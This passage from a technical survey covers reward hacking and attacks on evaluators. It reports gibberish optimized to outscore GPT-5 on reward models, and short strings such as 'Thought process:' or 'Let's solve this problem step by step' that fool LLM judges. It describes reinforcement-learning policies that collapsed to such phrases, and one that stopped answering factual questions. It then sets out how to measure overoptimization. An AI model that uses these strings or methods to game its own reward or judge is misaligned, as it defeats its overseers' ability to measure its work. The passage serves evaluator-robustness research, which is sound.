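| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

The suggested-word search succeeded most often on every model and needed the fewest edits, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection against someone who can query the score. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool either, since the 3B Skywork model was harder to fool than the 8B one.

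Some of these successes may not be false high scores. In one example, the worse response was a guide to building a generator of racial slurs, and the better one was a refusal. The guide outscored the refusal after 195 word replacements, but by then it ended with statements that racist content is illegal and cannot be allowed. The edits had turned part of the guide into something like a refusal, which a good reward model might reasonably score higher. HotFlip needed 371 swaps on the same guide and left mostly nonsense, which is clearer evidence of a fault in the reward model.

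Tamber and colleagues also inserted an unrelated sentence into the better response and counted any rise in its score as a failure. The score rose in 2.33% of attempts on their own reward model and 2.01% on the 8B Skywork model. These rates are low, but each attempt takes only one insertion, and a policy that found an effective sentence could reuse it.

### Short strings that fool LLM judges

Attacks on LLM judges can be much simpler. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a single phrase that would raise the score of any text when added to the end. Their greedy search built the phrase one word at a time, trying every word in a vocabulary and keeping the one that raised the average score most. They ran it on FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters, using 40 summaries for one task and 24 dialogue responses for another. This search worked better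 than GCG.

The phrases transferred to other models. Raina and colleagues report that Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and ChatGPT could be made to give the maximum score regardless of the text. An attacker can therefore search using a substitute model that responds to similar patterns, without access to the target judge's weights or its scores during the search. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to fool than judges that scored each text separately. Flagging text with high perplexity, meaning text that is improbable under a language model, detected the phrases with some success.

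That filter would probably miss the strings that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, because some of them are ordinary. They noticed the problem during a reinforcement learning run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each response by comparing it with a known correct answer and replying yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking as correct.

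Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such strings, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", on a range of judges. On one set of questions covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted the strings as correct 51.4% of the time on average, and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct 66.2%. GPT-4o accepted them 10.4% of the time on average, and accepted the most successful string 28.9% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 averaged below 1%, with highest rates for a single string of 3.4% and 4.1%, although o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on a second set of questions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer judges.

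A judge that wrongly accepts "Let's solve this problem step by step" as an answer only 4% of the time can still matter during optimization. A policy that solves 1% of its problems would quadruple its reward by writing that sentence instead, though a policy that solves half of them would gain nothing. Zhao and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason before answering or taking a majority vote over several judgements did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones.

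### Reinforcement learning on the score alone

In the run that Zhao and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning found a weakness by accident. Zhang and colleagues used it deliberately to find their high-scoring gibberish. Their attack model received only the reward model's score for each response. For each prompt it wrote eight responses, and the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each score R with the others in the group:

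A = ( R − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group.

GRPO then makes the tokens of responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

An ordinary language model almost never writes gibberish, so this process would give it very little feedback about which gibberish scores well. Scrambling the vocabulary, as described earlier, solves this problem by making nearly every response gibberish from the first step. Training then only has to find the kind that scores highly.

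In the random permutation version, the attack model and the reward model share one vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also tried what they call identity mapping, in which the two models have different vocabularies. This version keeps the attack model's token numbers but decodes them with the reward model's vocabulary.

The training data was 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated eight responses to each of 100 new prompts. They attacked the Llama-based 8B Skywork model that Tamber and colleagues also tested, and a related model based on Qwen. The percentages are the shares of individual responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

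| Text scored | Llama reward model, mean score | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen reward model, mean score | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Before training, the permuted responses to the Llama model had an average score of −18.15, well below random tokens, and only about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's responses. Scrambling alone therefore did not produce high scores, and the rise of nearly 62 points came from training on the reward model's scores.

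The identity-mapping attack on the Llama model depended on length. Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses at 256-token intervals and scored each piece. Every piece of up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average. The mean score then jumped from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to more than +30 at 2,048. Length alone does not explain the jump, because the random sequences were also 2,048 tokens long. Training rewarded only complete responses, so it did not optimize the shorter pieces to score well. A developer who tested this reward model only on responses of up to 1,792 tokens would have missed these inputs.

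Someone who can query the score can therefore find such gibberish without access to the weights, gradients or a second reward model. Ordinary training may never produce it, because that training does not remap tokens and usually includes a KL penalty.

To estimate that penalty roughly, suppose the original model gives each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of one in 100,000. A policy that always wrote this response would have a KL divergence of about 23,600 nats. With β = 0.01, the penalty would be 236 points, compared with a gain of 26 points over GPT-5's average. The real penalty would be smaller, since the gibberish is repetitive and its later tokens are easier to predict, but it could easily outweigh the gain. The scores also don't show which patterns in the gibberish the reward model responds to.

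### Process reward models under increasing pressure

Reinforcement learning can also find false high scores without a remapping. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution rather than only the final answer. They tested the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to identify the first wrong step, so they used its lowest score for any step. They applied three levels of pressure.

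At the first level, which involved no optimization, GPT-4o altered existing solutions in eight ways, and Tiwari and colleagues measured how the scores changed. Four kinds of edit, such as rephrasing or adding words, kept the meaning and changed the average score by no more than 0.04. The other four broke the link between question and solution or damaged the reasoning. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, but the 7B Skywork model's by only 0.15.

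Tiwari and colleagues report results that are hard to reconcile for solutions paired with an unrelated question. They describe Skywork as reliably penalizing the mismatch and Qwen as mostly missing it, but the average drop in score they report is larger for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

The second level used a gradient search to find tokens to add to flawed solutions, which required access to the evaluator's weights. The search began with a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each added position. It adjusted the mixtures to raise the score, with a growing penalty that pushed each position towards a single token. Tiwari and colleagues ran it on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then added the same tokens to eight solutions to 2025 problems.

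On the 1.5B Skywork model, 100 added tokens raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954, and from 0.305 to 0.924 on the 2025 solutions. The tokens were mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting. The 7B version's score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352 at best, and the Qwen model's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with 100 tokens. Each set has only eight solutions, so small differences mean little, but the increase for the 1.5B model is too large to be due to sampling.

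Adding a single embedding that did not have to match any real token raised the 1.5B model's score substantially, while the best single real token found raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289. An embedding search can therefore reveal a weakness that real text of the same length barely triggers.

At the third level, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on the 2024 problems, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. With the 1.5B Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. Low accuracy is expected because these problems are hard for such a small model, but a sound evaluator would have kept the score low too.

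The policy trained against the Qwen reward model ended up answering every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The policy in Zhao and colleagues' failed run produced almost the same sentence. The Qwen reward model learned to find wrong steps, and a response with no mathematics has no wrong steps. The model therefore gives such a response a high score without measuring whether it solves the problem.

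The Skywork policy kept writing solutions, and Tiwari and colleagues tried to find out what had raised their scores. They rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The original policy had averaged 0.246 and the trained one 0.641, and rephrasing brought the latter down to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. Rephrasing had cost ordinary solutions only about 0.02 in the first-level test, though that test used the 7B model. The remaining 57% survived rephrasing, which does not make it better reasoning, since almost none of the trained policy's answers to the 2024 problems were correct. The 43% applies only to the 1.5B Skywork model on the 2025 problems.

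### When a search finds nothing

After the token search at the second level, Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the Qwen model resists optimization entirely. But at the third level, which used reinforcement learning, the model gave a perfect score to an empty sentence. The token search could only add text to a flawed solution, and the wrong step that remained could hold down the lowest score, whereas reinforcement learning could leave out the solution altogether. A failed search shows at most that there are no false high scores among the inputs it can reach, so a developer who intends to use reinforcement learning should include a trial run of it in the test.

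A search can also fail because it stops too early. Tamber and colleagues attacked two retrievers, models that rank passages by their relevance to a query. One was trained normally and the other was trained to resist random character and word edits. A search with 8 versions, 8 variants of each and 128 steps succeeded 72.16% of the time against the first and 9.28% against the second. When they doubled the number of versions and of variants and allowed 512 steps, scoring up to 16 times as many candidates, the success rates rose to 99.66% and 78.01%. The training to resist edits seemed to cut successful attacks by nearly nine in ten in the smaller search, but it cut them by only about one in five in the larger search.

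The average number of edits is more informative when most attacks eventually succeed. It can show that one evaluator takes three times as many edits to fool as another, even if a long enough search fools both. Such tests take a lot of compute. Tamber and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one H100 graphics processor to run a full HotFlip search against a 3B reward model.

For images, the usual check is to give PGD more steps and more starting points until the success rate stops rising. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) compares 100 steps with 1,000 and finds that accuracy drops only marginally, and that it also holds up under random restarts. The paper presents this as evidence against gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless for finding bad inputs but leaves those inputs in place. This evidence is limited because a misleading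 gradient would still be misleading after 1,000 steps. A search that uses only scores is a better test for masking because it does not follow the gradient.

Randomness in an evaluator's output causes the opposite error. The classifier in that paper gives slightly different outputs each time and can decline to classify an image. It will eventually reject even an unaltered image if someone submits it often enough, and an attacker making many attempts would count this as a success. The same can happen with an LLM judge that samples its verdicts. Scoring each apparent success several more times will show whether the input or luck produced the high score.

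## Measuring when further optimization stops helping

A developer can search for inputs that an evaluator wrongly scores highly and find some, without learning how far they can optimize against the evaluator before these errors matter. A policy may improve for a long time before it encounters any of the errors. To find when improvement ends, the developer plots the target score and a reference score against the amount of optimization.

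### Plotting the two scores

The horizontal axis shows optimization pressure, which might be the n in best-of-n sampling, the number of reinforcement learning steps or the KL divergence from the original policy. At each point, the developer scores the same outputs with both the target and reference measures and averages each score over many prompts. The target score usually keeps rising, while the reference score may rise with it, level off or fall.

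Raw reward-model scores have no natural zero or unit, so the two curves need a common scale. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, subtract each score's mean on a fixed set of ordinary outputs and divide by its standard deviation there. They then calculate how much of the target score's gain the reference score fails to match:

unmatched share = 1 − (gain in reference score) / (gain in target score).

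A value of 0 means the whole gain is real, 1 means none of it is, and a value above 1 means the outputs are worse than at the start. Wang and colleagues don't compute the share until the target score has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations, because dividing by a smaller gain makes the share unstable.

A single prompt is too noisy to show when further optimization stops helping, and the trend appears only in the average over many questions. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n sampling picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the target score from 0.23 to 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

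A best-of-n curve doesn't need fresh samples for every n. The developer can draw N answers to a prompt once and rank them by target score. In a random subset of n of them, the answer ranked i-th from the bottom is the best with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the reference scores with these weights gives the expected result for any n up to N.

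### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

The formula for best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, has a short derivation. For any answer, let u be the probability that a fresh answer from the original policy scores lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

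KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n. The result is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each further tenfold increase adds only about 2.3 nats.

This derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that when ties are possible, the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, which is usually true of long answers but not of one-word verdicts. For short outputs, the paper offers an estimator that uses the original model's probability for the selected answer.

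### How the reference score rises and falls

Drawing such curves precisely with human ratings would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from Ouyang and colleagues, as the reference. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained target reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

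They write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Setting the original policy's score to zero, they found that the reference score follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the best-of-n form after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the form predicted the new scores well. The reinforcement learning form is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold there, and Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

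Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The reference score is highest at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1.25. At that point the KL divergence is d² = 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
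| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The score returns to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n sampling with these coefficients would therefore almost never leave a developer worse off than not optimizing, but most of the compute would be wasted. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds only 0.07 to the score.

The flat top also makes the peak hard to locate. If reference scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the developer scores 500 separate answers at each setting, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 0.06, so the fall of 0.09 between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000 could easily be missed. Using the same prompts at both settings reduces the error, because some prompts get better answers than others at either setting.

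Larger target reward models had a smaller β, so the reference score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of size, and found weak evidence for this.

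Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between target and gold scores. This comparison covers only two sizes, so the result may not hold for much larger policies.

Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the target score the policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

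### Why KL is a poor common scale

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to reach its peak and to go past it. The coefficients in the two methods' formulas are not comparable either. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at d = e⁴, a KL of nearly 3,000 nats. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither score, such as its choice between two equally good phrasings, and this uses up KL without adding optimization pressure. When they plotted the gold score against the target score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

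A low KL divergence does not prove safety. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning run on legal questions that used accuracy on 84 held-out examples as the reference.

| Training step | KL (approximate) | Target score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by a third, from 42 correct answers out of 84 to 28, while the reported KL stayed below 0.01. With so few examples, the drop could partly be luck, but the later results leave little doubt that accuracy fell. On a larger set of 320 examples, the finished model got 141 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of the original's mistakes. Some training software reports KL as an average per token, so a low value can still mean a large total divergence over a long answer.

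### Levelling off without a fall

Human ratings can show the same rise and fall as a gold reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries from policies trained with PPO to different distances from the starting model. As the distance grew, the summaries improved and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

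Wang and colleagues found a milder pattern. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps against reward models of similar size, with a KL penalty. The reference score was the average of the scores from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. By the end, the unmatched share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the reward model, but the reference score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run, the reference score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

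A developer who waits for the reference score to fall may therefore keep training long after the gains have stopped. The answers can also change in unwanted ways while the average reference score does not fall. In the same experiments, the share of plain factual questions that a Llama policy left unanswered rose from 21% to 98% when it was trained against a Llama reward model. It typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Wang and colleagues found this by testing the policies on a separate set of 300 factual questions.

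### How much optimization the data can support

More training data reduces the unmatched share. In best-of-n sampling at n = 64, Wang and colleagues measured it at 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes that the best achievable gain in the reference score grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

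The theory behind this law treats optimization as choosing from a pool of possible answers. The quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of the pool relevant. The average gain over the original policy is then at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The K term matches what best-of-n sampling can do with a perfect evaluator. For large n, the best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and selecting it uses about log n nats. The M term reflects limited information, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing an answer that appears in no comparison gives no expected gain, because nothing is known about it.

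If p = 1, the two limits meet at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. Raising the KL budget beyond those points cannot help. The 500-fold increase in data raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

To test the law, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the reference and trained target reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average reference score for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance between the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels contained realistic noise, log M fitted this model's peaks slightly better than √(log M). The results are strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but much weaker evidence for the square root, because √(log M) only rises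 from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range of M and has nearly the same shape as log M.

The theory also doesn't explain why a reference score should fall. Its proof uses a target score equal to the expected quality of each answer given the comparisons. That score stays right on average even after optimization, so no gap opens between it and the reference score, and gains level off once the information in the comparisons is used up. The reference score can fall only if the evaluator uses its data less well than this, as real evaluators do.

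### What can cause a gap

These curves record a difference between two averages. They don't identify the inputs responsible, and random error can produce a gap without any adversarial input. Suppose that the target score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with target score t is

t · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) ).

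If quality (X) and error (Z) both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any target score is noise on average. The best of 1,000 answers has an average target score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3. The 2.3-point gap comes entirely from selecting answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for policies trained with a KL penalty. Even if the target score's errors average zero, a policy optimized on it does worse than one optimized on the reference, and the size of the loss depends on the mean squared error and on how weak the penalty is.

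With normally distributed noise, the reference score still rises whenever the target score does. Gao and colleagues infer that the falls they observed in the reference score have another cause or come from noise with a different distribution. They expect the main cause to be outputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They did not test this interpretation of β. Length is also a visible shortcut, so even if they are right, the fall need not involve non-robust features.

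A different noise distribution is enough to make average quality fall as n grows. Suppose that, in addition to the normal noise, one answer in 1,000 gets 100 extra points at random. At n = 100, such an answer is present about 10% of the time, and the average quality of the selected answer is about 1.6. At n = 1,000, at least one is present 63% of the time and one is then always selected, so the average drops to just under 1.0. Average quality rises and then falls, as it would if the policy had found a weakness, even though the errors follow no pattern that a policy could learn.

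The shape of the curve also depends on which outputs the errors affect and on what the optimizer can change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact model with a handful of possible outputs and two faulty target scores, each with a largest error of 0.9. The first score overrates rare, bad outputs. An optimizer that could change the probability of every output raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before it fell to 0.40, while an optimizer limited to a single parameter finished at 0.60. The second score overrates an output that was already common, and with this score the limited optimizer finished with a true reward of about 0.04. A curve measured with one optimizer may therefore be of little use for predicting the results of another, even when the evaluator is the same.

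### Forecasting the start of the curve

It would be useful to know the curve before optimizing. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate its start from a set of outputs that several people have rated. They imagine giving slightly more weight to outputs with high target scores, and show that the average human rating then rises by about

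A √KL + B · KL.

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Let J be an output's human rating minus the average, and Z its target score after scaling to mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficients are

A = √2 · E[J Z]

B = E[J Z²] − (2/3) · E[J Z] · E[Z³].

A reflects the ordinary correlation between the two scores. B also depends on how people rate the outputs with extreme target scores, so two evaluators with the same correlation can have different curves. For instance, if the highest-scoring outputs are no better than average, B tends to be negative and the gains slow sooner.

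On ratings of summaries, translations and stories, Choi and colleagues predicted the gains on held-out items more accurately with both coefficients, A and B, than with A alone. But they checked the forecasts only up to a KL of 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 sampling can reach 0.19. When they fine-tuned a language model, with another reward model as the reference, the gain was about half of what the idealized reweighting would give at the same KL. A negative B shows that gains are slowing near the start, but it cannot locate the peak or prove that there is one.

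### Choosing a reference score

All these methods depend on a reference score that does not share the target's weaknesses. The Inception Score, a common measure for image generators, can fail this requirement. It is high when a separate classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across the set. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made images by maximizing the class scores of an adversarially trained classifier. On ImageNet, these images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time.

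The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) gave the opposite ranking. It compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower values are better. The classifier's images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain the high Inception Score by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which can transfer to the Inception classifier even though nobody optimized them against it.

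They did not test this explanation, and others are possible. The classifier's images show recognizable features of their classes, which would make any good classifier more confident. The image sizes also differed. The classifier's images were 224 pixels a side and BigGAN's were 256, and BigGAN's score drops to 166.5 at 128 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's images scored only 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22. Judging by the Inception Score alone, someone would have concluded that the classifier produced the more realistic ImageNet pictures. FID uses features from the same Inception network, so it is not fully independent, but it compares the images with real photographs and so penalizes images that are classified confidently but differ from real ones.

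A reference that checks the intended concept without a learned model is usually safer than a second learned evaluator. Answers to legal and mathematical questions can often be compared with known answers, and programs can be tested. If a learned reference is unavoidable, it should differ from the target in its training data and labels as well as its size. Gao and colleagues' gold model supplied all the labels for their target reward models. If the gold model scores a worse output higher, the target models are trained to do the same, and the gold score cannot reveal the mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

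Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two reward models built on different language models. The two scores had a correlation of 0.925 on ordinary outputs, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one of them gave Zhang and colleagues' gibberish an average of 43.78 points. Wang and colleagues also checked the averaged score against LLM judges from two other model families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of pairs. Such checks are most useful on heavily optimized outputs, where evaluators that agree on ordinary text can disagree.

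Using a reward model from the same family as the policy is a smaller problem. Wang and colleagues found that reward models rated outputs from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than reward models from other families did. This bias was present before selection and barely changed as n rose to 256. It could distort a comparison between policies from different families but would hardly change the shape of a single policy's curve.

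The reference must also stay out of the optimization. In some later runs, Wang and colleagues included the gold score in the training reward for a share of the outputs, so they stopped treating it as a neutral measure for those runs and compared the policies by the LLM judges' verdicts instead. Using the reference to choose n or a stopping point is a mild form of the same problem, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck. A developer can choose the setting on one set of prompts and report the reference score on another.

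Human ratings are also flawed, because raters see only what an output looks like. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained from human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A sensor in the hand would have helped there, unlike more ratings from the same camera angle.

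## Working out what a false high score relies on

When the target score keeps rising and the reference score does not, a developer knows that optimization has stopped helping but not why, because several causes can produce the same two curves. Each cause has its own remedy, and the wrong remedy can lower accuracy or waste compute without reducing false high scores.

### Four causes and their remedies

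If an evaluator relies on a non-robust feature, more data of the same kind will not fix this, because the feature predicts the label in the new data too. Adversarial training reduces the reliance but usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

An adversarial bug is an input that exploits a quirk of one trained model. A second model with different random starting weights usually lacks the quirk, even if trained on the same data. Averaging the scores of several models can therefore help, as can training methods that leave fewer quirks. Neither remedy requires discarding useful information.

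Visible shortcuts are patterns that people can see, such as response length, markdown formatting and emojis, which Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) list among the patterns that policies exploit in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Training against tiny changes does little about these shortcuts, because a change such as doubling an answer's length is too large to be included. The direct remedy is different training data, such as comparisons in which the longer answer is worse.

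Extrapolation means that the input is so unlike the training data that training did little to make the evaluator score it correctly. In the linear example, this happens when an optimizer sets the first coordinate to 50. A developer can limit how far the optimization moves, or have people label some of the new outputs and retrain the evaluator on them. An evaluator that is robust to small changes around ordinary inputs can still score inputs this far away incorrectly.

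These causes can combine. For example, length is a shortcut, and once the policy writes answers longer than any in the evaluator's training data, the evaluator is also extrapolating.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

An ordinary PGD attack can use non-robust features and bugs together. Nakkiran gives the example of changing a photograph of a dog until a classifier labels it a plane. Planes usually appear against blue sky, so following the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, which adds a pattern that does help identify planes.

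To keep such patterns out, Nakkiran trained a network f on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For an image x of class y and a target class t, the search lowers

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the classification loss. Lowering L(f, x, t) moves the attacked network towards the target class, while the average keeps the other ten on the correct class. Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search, and repeated the shifted-label version of the relabeling experiment with them. The last two columns of the table show how often the retrained network gave ordinary test images their true class and how often it gave them the next class in the list.

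| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After retraining: true class | After retraining: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

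Nakkiran's attack fooled the attacked network almost as often as PGD did but almost never fooled a new one. The retrained networks learned to assign the shifted label to the visible object and learned nothing useful from the perturbations. The method may partly explain this, because keeping the ten networks on the correct class also strengthens the patterns they use to recognize it, so the altered images may show the original class more clearly than ordinary PGD images do. The near-zero transfer is stronger evidence than the retraining result that the attacked network had weaknesses of its own.

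Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist but reply that removing them would still leave the non-robust features. They also report that Nakkiran's dataset falls on the trend line relating how often adversarial examples transfer to how much a new network can learn from them.

Nakkiran also showed how a bug can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. The images were all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values near −1 and +1, a classifier that checks only whether the image is light or dark withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from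 memorizing the wrong labels.

Human preference data are also noisy, because labelers often disagree. A reward model trained until it fits every comparison might acquire bugs in the same way, though Nakkiran tested only images.

### A measure of shared patterns

Most attacks do not try to avoid transfer, so their results may lie anywhere between the two extremes. Crawford and colleagues propose a measure of how far an adversarial example changes patterns that separately trained networks also use. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, with different random starting weights, and average their output probabilities. Let p(x) be this average for the original image and p(x′) the average for the altered one. The measure is

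D = JS( p(x), p(x′) ) / typical JS for two ordinary images of the two classes,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. A value of D near 1 means that the attack changed the four networks' output about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would. A value near 0 means that the attack fooled one network and hardly affected the others, which Crawford and colleagues treat as a bug.

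The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with D below 0.1, for different limits on the change to each pixel. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low under small changes to its weights, and adversarial training does the same for small changes to the input.

| Training method | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
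| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| SAM | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Adversarial | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

Against the ordinary network, weak attacks mostly found bugs, while strong ones almost never did. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a bug often needs a smaller change to the input than a non-robust feature, and that gradient attacks tend to use non-robust features once the limit on the size of the change allows it.

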